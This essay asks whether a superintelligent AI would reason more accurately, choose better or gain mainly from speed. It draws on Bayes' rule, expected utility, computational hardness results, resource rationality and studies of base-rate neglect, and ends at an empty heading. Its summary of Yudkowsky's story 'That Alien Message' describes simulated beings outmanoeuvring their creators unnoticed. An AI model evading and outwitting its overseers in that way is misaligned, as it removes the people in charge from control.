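# Would a more-than-human intelligence reason and decide better, and how much would faster thinking matter?

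## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence, or more-than-human intelligence, is a system that clearly outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in roughly this way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, and he counted wisdom and social skills among those areas as well as creative work in science. People who expect such machines often predict that they would follow the ideal rules for revising beliefs and choosing actions more closely than humans do. They also predict that the machines would think much faster, and that speed by itself would bring decisive advantages in discovery and technology.

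The prediction about ideal rules needs splitting, because beliefs and actions have different standards. Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, an essay that much of this debate takes its vocabulary from, separates epistemic rationality (systematically making your beliefs more accurate) from instrumental rationality (systematically achieving what you value). That leaves three claims:

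- The accuracy claim: from the same evidence, a machine could form more accurate beliefs than a person.
- The choice claim: given its beliefs and its goals, a machine could choose better actions than a person would.
- The speed claim: a machine that reasoned no better than a person, only much faster, would still have a large advantage.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Someone who reasons well can still decide badly, as when an excellent forecaster gambles away a salary. More time to think doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since a mediocre chess player with a year for each move will still miss good moves.

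If "superintelligent" simply means "better at everything intellectual", then a superintelligent machine reasons better by definition. Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) argued that people would need to invent nothing more after superintelligence, because such a machine is by definition a far better inventor than any of them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses a more recent book of building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The article was disputing a prediction of human extinction, but its objection applies here too. The definition leaves open how much room there is above human performance, whether the methods used to build real AI systems can produce such a machine, and how much speed adds.

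### Revising beliefs

The ideal rule for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

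$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Medical screening is the standard illustration. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) gives the example of a region where 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of the women who don't. True positives are therefore 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of all women, and false positives are 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer (the posterior) is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9.2%. The calculation is easier with counts of people than with percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer.

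Most doctors do not see this unaided. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered that the chance was 80% to 90%, and another 19% said 1%. After a training session that recast the percentages as counts, 87% could do the calculation. He adds that the format makes no difference to a computer program, which is true, and for decades a pocket calculator has been able to do this calculation more reliably than most gynaecologists. But somebody had already found the three numbers and chosen the hypothesis to test. The accuracy claim is interesting only for problems where nobody has done that.

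The same calculation can be done in odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely with cancer as without (90% against 9%), so the odds become 10 to 99, which is again 9.2%. A doctor who says 80% is reasoning badly from the evidence, but even one who reasons perfectly and says 9% doesn't know whether this patient is ill. To learn more, she needs a second test. If its errors are independent of the first test's errors, another positive result multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 99, or just over 50%. She couldn't reach that figure by reasoning better or faster about the first mammogram. Arguments about superintelligence often confuse reasoning better, reasoning faster and having more evidence, and this example helps to keep them separate.

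Bayes' rule does not specify where the prior comes from. Poole and Mackworth (2026), in *The Essence of Intelligence*, point out that the probability of symptoms given a disease stays stable across times and populations, whereas the probability of having the disease depends on factors such as where the patient is and whether a friend is sick. If 10% of women have the cancer, the same positive mammogram means a woman has about a 53% chance of having it. Two flawless reasoners with different priors can therefore disagree about the same test result. Part of what people mean by better judgement in a machine is better priors, which the machine would have to learn from earlier evidence.

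Coherence is a weaker demand than accuracy. It requires only that a set of beliefs be consistent with the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky's example is a person who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all. These judgements are inconsistent because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Coherence is easy to test because the tester doesn't need to know anything about Bill, but a perfectly coherent person can be wrong about nearly everything. As Yudkowsky concedes, no real mind can do full Bayesian reasoning on most real problems, so the accuracy claim has to be about coming closer to it.

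### Choosing actions

The matching ideal for action is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. An outcome's utility measures how much the chooser prefers it to the alternatives.

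Suppose someone offers you either $40 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Either choice can be right, depending on how much you value extra money. If every dollar is worth as much to you as the last, the flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, which beats 40, so you should flip. If extra money matters less to you the more you have, and your utility is, say, the square root of the sum won, the flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the sure payment has a utility of about 6.3, so you should take the $40.

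Now suppose the coin comes up heads only 30% of the time. The flip is then worth $30 to the person who values every dollar equally, so the sure $40 is better. If he believes the coin is fair, he will flip anyway. His belief is wrong, but he chose correctly given that belief, which is why the choice claim has to hold beliefs fixed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a different kind of failure, one of choice itself, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aesop's fox leaps for some grapes, misses, and declares them sour. Later it refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them. Either the leaping wasted energy or the fox is now passing up grapes it wants. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that makes the general point. Roughly, anything that pursues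 some outcomes over others either wastes resources in this way or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds with the same starting information tend to converge as they get better at predicting, because their predictions have to match the same world. Their goals don't converge in this way, and two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. "Better choices" in the choice claim therefore means better by the machine's own goals, which need not be anyone else's.

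The standard for choice is also more contested than the example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

### The original case

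In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list advantages a machine might have over people, including speed, serial depth (how many steps a mind can take one after another in a given time), the ability to make copies, and "improved rationality". They argued that people fall well short of the ideals of probability and decision theory, and that someone could program a machine to be vastly more rational.

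Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. One of his four categories of advantage consists of human handicaps that a digital mind might lack. He argues that people make systematic errors whose causes are particular to human brains and their history. A digital mind need not share those causes, so it need not make the same errors.

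The example of the gynaecologists is enough to show that people make systematic errors. The step about causes is harder, and Sotala offers several candidates. One is that people replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer how fast it has been growing so far. Another is limited processing power. Sotala cites Keith Stanovich and Richard West's finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that this limit explains at least some of the errors. He also considers whether evolution favoured socially useful beliefs over true ones, such as an inflated confidence that attracts allies. A mind without that bias might be far better at finding correct theories.

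Some of these causes support the conclusion more strongly than others. A machine without our evolutionary history has no obvious reason to flatter itself. But some shortcuts may be the best possible use of limited time and memory, an idea that later researchers developed under the name resource rationality. A machine with more computation could drop the human shortcuts and would then need others, because its computation is finite too. Sotala himself wrote that overcoming biases depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and that improving a mind could be difficult and slow if intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it.

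Sotala makes the speed claim in nearly pure form. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year, and he thought this would let it outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. The advantage depends heavily on those resources, since a fast thinker who shares one laboratory with slow ones has to wait for the same experiments. Sotala acknowledged a similar limit when he wrote that faster researchers designing faster computers would eventually hit a bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much larger claim in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their supplement. They argue that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, before any improvement in the quality of thought, and that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

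Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is probably the best-known source for such lists, and its list omits rationality. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the ten entries, which range from the speed of computing elements to the sharing of memories between copies. The closest entry to improved rationality covers new mental modules and algorithms. There Bostrom imagines a mind with dedicated machinery for engineering or business strategy, like the machinery people have for vision. Such a mind could be a superb engineer without being any better at weighing evidence in general. Speed is on all three lists. So even among people who expected superintelligence, the claim that it would reason more accurately was less common than the claim that it would think faster.

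The same book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The accuracy and choice claims are mostly about quality, and the speed claim is about a machine that is only faster. The collective form is different from speed, because ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does, while one person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time.

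Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks (2019) found this an odd conclusion to draw about intelligence that is merely faster. It is odd if some ideas are beyond a human-quality mind however long it works. Even then, Bostrom could be right. If human researchers could eventually build a quality superintelligence, a much faster mind like theirs could do it sooner, provided that the work is mostly thinking. If they never could, speed alone probably wouldn't help.

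### From written programs to trained networks

Writers on this subject in 2012 mostly had in mind programs whose methods somebody had written down. In Sotala's simplest example of self-improvement, a machine running a standard algorithm finds a paper with a better version and switches to it. Muehlhauser and Salamon's machine would likewise be rational because its makers had written it that way. Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. Nobody programs such a model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Whatever skill it has at weighing evidence is encoded in billions of numerical settings that the training process adjusted.

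The training does push in a Bayesian direction, though, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain. Suppose an outcome has an 80% chance, and developers reward a model by the probability it gave to whatever happened. A model that always gives the likelier outcome 100% scores 0.8 on average, while one that gives the true probabilities, 80% and 20%, scores only 0.68 (the supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the times when the less likely outcome occurs). Developers therefore reward the logarithm of the probability instead. The model that gives the true probabilities then averages about −0.50 and one that gives 99% averages about −0.93, while a model that gives 100% takes an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong. The best strategy under this score is to report the true probabilities given everything seen so far, which are the ones Bayes' rule would yield. A network can thus move towards Bayesian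 answers without anyone stating the rule.

But this score rewards predicting text, and people wrote most of the text. A perfect predictor of what those 160 gynaecologists would write about the mammogram would usually predict the wrong answer. Later training on problems with checkable solutions favours correct answers, but it is hard to say in advance how far it will offset this effect. Developers also can't simply open the network and correct its reasoning about evidence because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, real systems do not have cleanly separate parts for predicting and for steering. A programmer can no longer decide whether a system that learned from human writing has human biases, though Sotala had written that an AI might never have them. The way to find out is to give the models the same problems that people get wrong.

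## How close any finite mind can come to ideal reasoning

Tests can show how people and AI models compare with each other, but not how much better than both a mind could become. That depends on how much calculation a finite mind can do with its evidence and on how many conclusions the evidence supports. More computing power allows more calculation but doesn't change what the evidence supports.

### Ideals that no computer can run

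Bayes' rule takes the hypotheses and their priors as given. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to supply both, which now bears the name Solomonoff induction. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that give a probability to each possible next observation. The prior of a program halves with every extra bit of its length, so a program p of |p| bits starts with a weight of 2^−|p|. A program ten bits longer than a rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, and ten observations that are each twice as likely under the longer program bring the two level. The prediction is the weighted sum over all programs:

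$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}\,P_p(x)$$

Here P_p(x) is the probability that program p gives to the data x. If a program of K bits describes the process that generates the data, it contributes one term to the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K times the probability that this program gives to x. Solomonoff induction therefore never falls more than K bits behind someone who knew the true program from the start, on the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models. This holds however long the data run on, even though the method begins with no knowledge of the world.

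Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action around 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats every program as a possible environment, weights the programs the same way, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Nobody could build either one, even with unlimited money and hardware. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A computer could get closer to the right answer by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how close it was. There is also more than one version of the ideal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the priors by a limited factor, which matters little when there is plenty of data but a lot when evidence is scarce.

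### Why exact calculation explodes

A more modest aim is to apply Bayes' rule exactly to a fixed list of facts. Suppose a doctor keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, covering diseases, symptoms and test results. A complete account of how these facts go together needs a probability for each of the 2^30 possible combinations, or about a billion probabilities. For 100 facts, it needs about 10^30. Each extra fact doubles the number of probabilities, so a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about twenty more facts.

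Most facts don't depend directly on most others, though. A Bayesian network (or belief network) uses this by recording only how each variable's probability depends on a few "parents". If none of the 30 variables has more than three parents, each needs at most eight numbers, so 240 numbers are enough to describe the whole system. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, the size of the description in many interesting cases grows in proportion to the number of variables rather than exponentially.

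A probability model with a short description can still be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks (working out the probability of some variables given the values of others) is NP-hard. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

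The reason, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. A puzzle might have 30 switches and a list of rules such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off". In the network, each switch is a fair coin flip, each rule is a variable that is true exactly when the switches obey it, and a last variable is true exactly when all the rules hold. The probability that this last variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^30, so anyone who could calculate it would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

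Settling for a rough answer sounds like the obvious way out. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it doesn't work in general. Their result covers estimates of a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5, and the argument runs roughly like this. Ask for the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the rules hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability must be above zero, so some solution has switch 1 on. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability must be below one, so some solution has switch 1 off. Set the switch accordingly and ask about switch 2. After 30 questions you have a solution, if there is one. Even a method that could be wrong by 0.49 would therefore solve every such puzzle. (An error of 0.5 is no achievement, since the answer "one half" is always that close.)

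Estimating the true value to within a fixed factor is just as hard. Using random numbers and accepting a small chance of failure does not help either, unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

These worst-case results show that no fast method handles every network, but they leave open how hard typical networks are. In 1997 Dagum and Luby themselves found a large class of networks that a fast randomised method can approximate. The method works when no variable's probability changes by too large a ratio as its parents change. If pneumonia raises the chance of a cough from 5% to 60%, the ratio is 12, which is small enough. In the logic puzzle, flipping a single switch can take a rule from certainly false to certainly true, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty. In this respect, the noisy evidence that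 doctors work with is easier to handle than a puzzle with strict rules.

### What sampling buys

Dagum and Luby's 1997 method uses sampling, a standard way to approximate Bayes' rule. A program draws random cases from the model and counts them instead of adding up every combination. In the mammogram example, it could simulate 10,000 women, each with a 1% chance of having cancer, and then give each a test result with the right probability. About 981 would test positive, and about 90 of those would have cancer. The estimate would be near the correct 9.2%, with a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points.

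The typical error of such a count is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability and N is the number of cases that count. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. A machine with 10,000 times the computing power of another can make its sampling error 100 times smaller, but most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, which even a slow mind can draw.

Sampling often runs faster than exact methods, as Dagum and Chavez (1993) noted in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, but it doesn't escape the explosion altogether. Although the number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, only the cases that match the evidence count. In the mammogram example, about one invented woman in ten matched. If a patient has had 20 independent tests, each as likely to come out one way as the other, only about one invented patient in a million will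 match her, and the program throws the rest away. Cleverer sampling methods waste fewer cases, but if the theorists are right about NP, every fast method must fail on some networks.

Researchers who model human thought as Bayesian have often replied to the hardness results by saying that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), reject that reply, citing proofs that the intractable computations in existing Bayesian models stay intractable even when only an approximation is required. They argue that the word "approximate" doesn't explain how a brain gets good answers quickly, though they don't deny that brains might use sampling or something like it. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, calls the idea that the mind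 approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" on any reasonable understanding of approximation. Likewise, someone who says that a superintelligence will approximate Bayes' rule still has to explain why its approximations would be good.

The best answer is that real problems have structure that a good method can use. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that even exact inference is manageable when each variable has few possible values and the network has a low treewidth, a measure of how far its connections are from forming a simple tree. Suppose the 30 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. A program can then pass a two-number summary along the chain and get the exact answer in about 30 short steps, without writing out the billion-entry table.

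Logic puzzles are in principle as hard as anything in NP, yet programs called SAT solvers can solve many large ones that come up in practice. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) takes the same approach to probabilities, with a method that is guaranteed to be fast on clearly defined kinds of problem. According to the paper, it isn't possible to tell in advance how much work a given problem will need, and users of SAT solvers face the same uncertainty.

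The hardness results describe worst cases that humans and machines share, however intelligent the machine, but they are poor evidence that people are already near the limit of good reasoning. When a problem has hidden structure, a mind that finds more of it can answer questions that others can't, and no theorem shows that the best human mathematicians or doctors are close to finding all there is.

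### The best use of a limited mind

If nobody can meet the ideal, a fairer standard is the best that a mind with given limits could do. AI researchers developed this idea in the 1980s and 1990s under the name bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a computer if no other program that the computer could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the standard to people and call it resource rationality. In simplified form, the best mental strategy h for a task is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it:

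$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of time and effort}]\big)$$

The set includes only strategies a human brain can carry out. Each strategy is weighed against what else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

Some well-known human errors look more reasonable by this standard. Suppose you have to guess, over and over, whether a light will flash red or green, and it flashes red 70% of the time at random. The best strategy is to always guess red, which wins 70% of the time. People tend to guess red about 70% of the time and green about 30%, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Someone who imagined the next flash once and guessed whatever came to mind would behave the same way. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues, who found that imagining a single outcome is best when acting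 takes at most three times as long as imagining. When the stakes are higher, it is worth imagining more outcomes, and in experiments people do move towards always choosing the better option as the money on offer increases.

Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they thought of, can be explained in a similar way. One way to sample from a Bayesian posterior is to start from any guess and repeatedly propose small changes, accepting or rejecting each by a random rule. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but if you stop early, your answer is still biased towards it. According to Lieder and Griffiths, many anchoring results are consistent with people stopping at about the point where another adjustment would no longer be worth making.

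They also report that people came fairly close to this standard in experiments on planning, achieving about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent. A machine with human limits and a perfect strategy would have done only a little better on that task, because people were already using their speed and memory fairly well. To do much better, it would have needed more speed or memory.

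This evidence comes from laboratory tasks with known rules, and even there it is mixed. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather too much evidence before deciding, so not all human errors come from using limited mental resources well. The method can also overstate how rational people are, because researchers may revise their assumptions about the mind's limits when a prediction fails. With enough freedom to choose those limits, they can make almost any bias look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

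In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths extends the argument by tracing many features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. We live for a few decades, each of us thinks with a single brain, and we pass on what we know slowly, mostly through language. Machines need not share these limits. A program can play more games of Go in training than anyone could play in a lifetime. Its owners can give it more hardware and copy everything it has learned to another machine in minutes.

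This supports part of Sotala's case that a digital mind might lack human handicaps. A machine that can keep calculating need not make errors that come from stopping early. But Griffiths argues that the same limits also produce human strengths, such as the ability to learn quickly and to break problems into parts. A child has to learn from few examples because she won't get many. The language model GPT-3 trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so it was under much less pressure to learn from few examples. A machine without our limits could therefore reason worse than people when there is little evidence.

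### Whether the ideal is a useful guide

Some people who expect superintelligence think it will look more and more like an ideal Bayesian reasoner as it improves. Richard Ngo criticized this way of thinking in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He objects to the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality which should shape how we think about less capable minds, whether human or artificial. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

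Ngo's main argument uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine invented by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a lookup table. Suppose the table contains the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. Blockhead would then behave like a perfect superintelligence. After fewer than 300 yes-or-no inputs, its table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody would study Blockhead to learn how advanced AI works, because it does nothing that resembles thinking. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian has the same defect. It simulates every possible universe and checks which ones fit the evidence, and he doubts that we can learn much about thinking from a process so unlike it.

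He also wrote a dialogue in which Alice tries to follow Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian never needs to revisit old evidence, because it drew every conclusion from that evidence when it arrived. Alice asks whether she should stop revisiting hers, and Bob says no, since she hasn't worked out all the consequences yet. She asks whether to consider every sceptical hypothesis, such as a demon that is deceiving her, and Bob tells her not to waste her time. An ideal Bayesian also gains nothing by making predictions before the results come in, so Alice suggests skipping them. Bob replies that she needs them to protect her from her own bias. By the end he recommends little except starting from base rates and updating often, and Alice points out that non-Bayesian statisticians say that too.

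The best reply came from a reader of Ngo's post, who compared Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine with the highest possible efficiency. The equations of thermodynamics don't improve an engine by themselves, but good engine designers know them, partly because the equations show how much improvement is left. An engine that draws heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can convert at most 62.5% of the heat into work, so a designer who has reached 40% can gain at most 22.5 percentage points.

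The comparison holds for small problems such as the mammogram question, where we can calculate exactly how far off a doctor's answer is. On open-ended questions, such as which scientific theory to work on next, nobody can calculate what Solomonoff induction would conclude, so we can't tell how much room for improvement is left. Ngo himself accepts that probabilities are a good way to express beliefs and that people should judge them by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The accuracy claim requires only this, and it could be true of a machine whose inner workings are nothing like Bayes' rule. Ngo's argument is stronger against attempts to predict from the ideal how a trained network will think or what mistakes it will make.

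### What three frames of a falling apple can show

Even a mind with unlimited computation can learn only as much as its evidence allows. Yudkowsky argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that this limit is far above anything people have reached. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to flicker, transmitting about one bit per second. After a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived, which form a single picture. The next picture starts to arrive ten years later. Scientists infer that the pictures show objects in a space with more dimensions than ours. They guess laws of motion from the second picture, revise them after the third, and predict the fifth almost exactly. Over the following ages, humanity works out that its world is a simulation, learns how its slow-witted creators think, and outmanoeuvres them before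 they notice.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody, not even Einstein, has come close to using the available evidence efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but the machine would be considering it directly. He says it might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

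The amount of data doesn't rule this out. A message of n bits can take 2^n different values, so it can distinguish at most 2^n hypotheses. Picking one out of a billion takes at least 30 bits. Yudkowsky puts this in terms of probability, saying that you can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of what remains. Someone who rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to get from a billion down to one, while someone who rules out only a quarter each time needs about 72. Better reasoning can therefore make up for a shortage of evidence, up to a point. An uncompressed video frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while a program stating the equations of general relativity would probably take only thousands.

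But most of those bits are about the colour of the apple, and Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. Some outcomes, such as the weather months ahead, also depend on details too fine for anyone to measure. This limit matters most in forecasting.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 that the apple video contains almost nothing about why things fall. More data of the same kind eventually adds little, and the 21st frame of a falling apple shows little that the first 20 didn't. Three frames could show that the apple is a solid object and that it speeds up, but not that masses attract each other. Even two apples half a metre apart would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, because the gravitational pull between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To detect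 such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

Other explanations fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that somewhere out of view there is an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

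Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid E)}{P(\text{Newton}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{Einstein})}{P(E\mid \text{Newton})}\times\frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})}$$

At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. At the Earth's surface the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so their predictions of the apple's position differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. Both theories therefore give the same probability to the pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds after the video are exactly the prior odds. However long a machine thought about those three frames, it could change the odds only by discovering that it had misjudged the prior, for instance because one of the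 theories is simpler than it had assumed.

titotal added a trick. The article opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Both pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

One decent reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be under consideration. A hypothesis can be under consideration without any evidence that favours it over its rivals.

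Another reply is that the prior odds may favor Newton less than they seem to. His theory seems like the natural default to us partly because we learn it first. A mind that was as comfortable with curved spaces as we are with flat ones might find Einstein's theory about as simple. titotal objects that anyone who programs a simulated apple would leave general relativity out as a waste of effort, and the machine can't know that its world isn't a simulation. But Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time, so a theory can be slow to simulate and still be simple. Even the spaceship helps Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein got to general relativity partly by thinking about why a person in a closed, accelerating cabin would feel just as if gravity were pulling on him.

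A superintelligence could plausibly have general relativity on its list of possible laws after three frames of video, but the video would have done little to put it there. A finite machine can't find the theory by running through every program in order of length, because there are about 10^90 programs of just 300 bits. It would have to develop the mathematics for its own sake, as Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. It would then have a long list of possible laws and no way to choose between many of them. titotal thinks an AI with the same information people had could work out the laws of physics far faster than they did, but would still need the experiments. Yudkowsky writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence wouldn't come close to using what it sees efficiently.

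Astronomy offers a better example of evidence that people were slow to use. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The modern figure for the discrepancy is about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers spent decades looking for a hidden planet that would explain it, until Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity in 1915. Here the two theories predict different orbits, and the measurements that favour Einstein's had been in print for more than 50 years. Riemann had presented the geometry Einstein used in 1854, and James Clerk Maxwell had published the equations of electromagnetism that led Einstein to special relativity in the 1860s. A better reasoner might have found the answer decades earlier without new observations.

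## How accurately people and AI systems revise their beliefs

Most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's example put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 80% to 90%, when the right answer was about 9%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. People attend to the new evidence and give too little weight to how common the condition was beforehand. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, set out a formula for such errors that goes back to the economist David Grether. In odds form it is:

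$$\text{posterior odds}=(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}\times(\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}$$

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β both equal 1. Someone gives too little weight to the base rate if α is below 1, and to the evidence if β is below 1. In the mammogram problem, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the prior odds are 1 to 99. A doctor who ignored the prior (α = 0) would get odds of 10 to 1, or 91%, which is close to what most of the gynaecologists said. One who gave the prior half its weight (α = 0.5) would say about 50%.

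In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told some people that the sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. The numbers made little difference to people's answers. People seemed to judge by how closely a sketch resembled their idea of an engineer, a shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky named the representativeness heuristic. Grether doubted that the finding carried over to economic decisions, because nobody can say exactly how much evidence a sketch contains. He wanted experiments with balls in urns, where the right answer can be calculated.

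### Two bingo cages

Grether and Mahmoud El-Gamal ran such an experiment with 257 students at four Californian universities and published it in 1995. Cage A held six balls, four of them marked N, and cage B held six balls, three of them marked N. The experimenters chose a cage by a random procedure, such as throwing a die, without letting the students see which it was. They then drew a ball six times, putting it back each time, and the students said which cage they thought the balls had come from.

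Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that the draws came from cage A, and four of the six were Ns. The better answer is B, because B was twice as likely to begin with and this sample is only 1.4 times as likely from A as from B. The probability of A is therefore about 41%. A student who goes by resemblance will say A, because four Ns in six draws exactly matches the mix in cage A. With five Ns, the probability of A rises to 58%, but a student with the opposite bias, conservatism (staying too close to the prior), may still say B.

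El-Gamal and Grether classed 47% of the students as Bayesians, 36% as relying on representativeness and 18% as conservative. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalyzed the data for 221 of the students with a statistical model that estimates both what a student believes and how erratically the student acts on it. They found no conservatives. They found that 51% of the students gave the sample too much weight relative to the prior, and the rest had roughly Bayesian beliefs with varying amounts of random error.

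The same team also reanalysed an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, who had asked 22 students in Virginia to report the probability of each cage instead of naming one. In that experiment, 45% of them had roughly Bayesian but noisy beliefs, and the others gave too much weight to the prior. Students therefore tended to give too much weight to the sample in one version of the task and to the prior in another, which makes it hard to describe either bias as a fixed human defect.

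### How biased beliefs can lead to good choices

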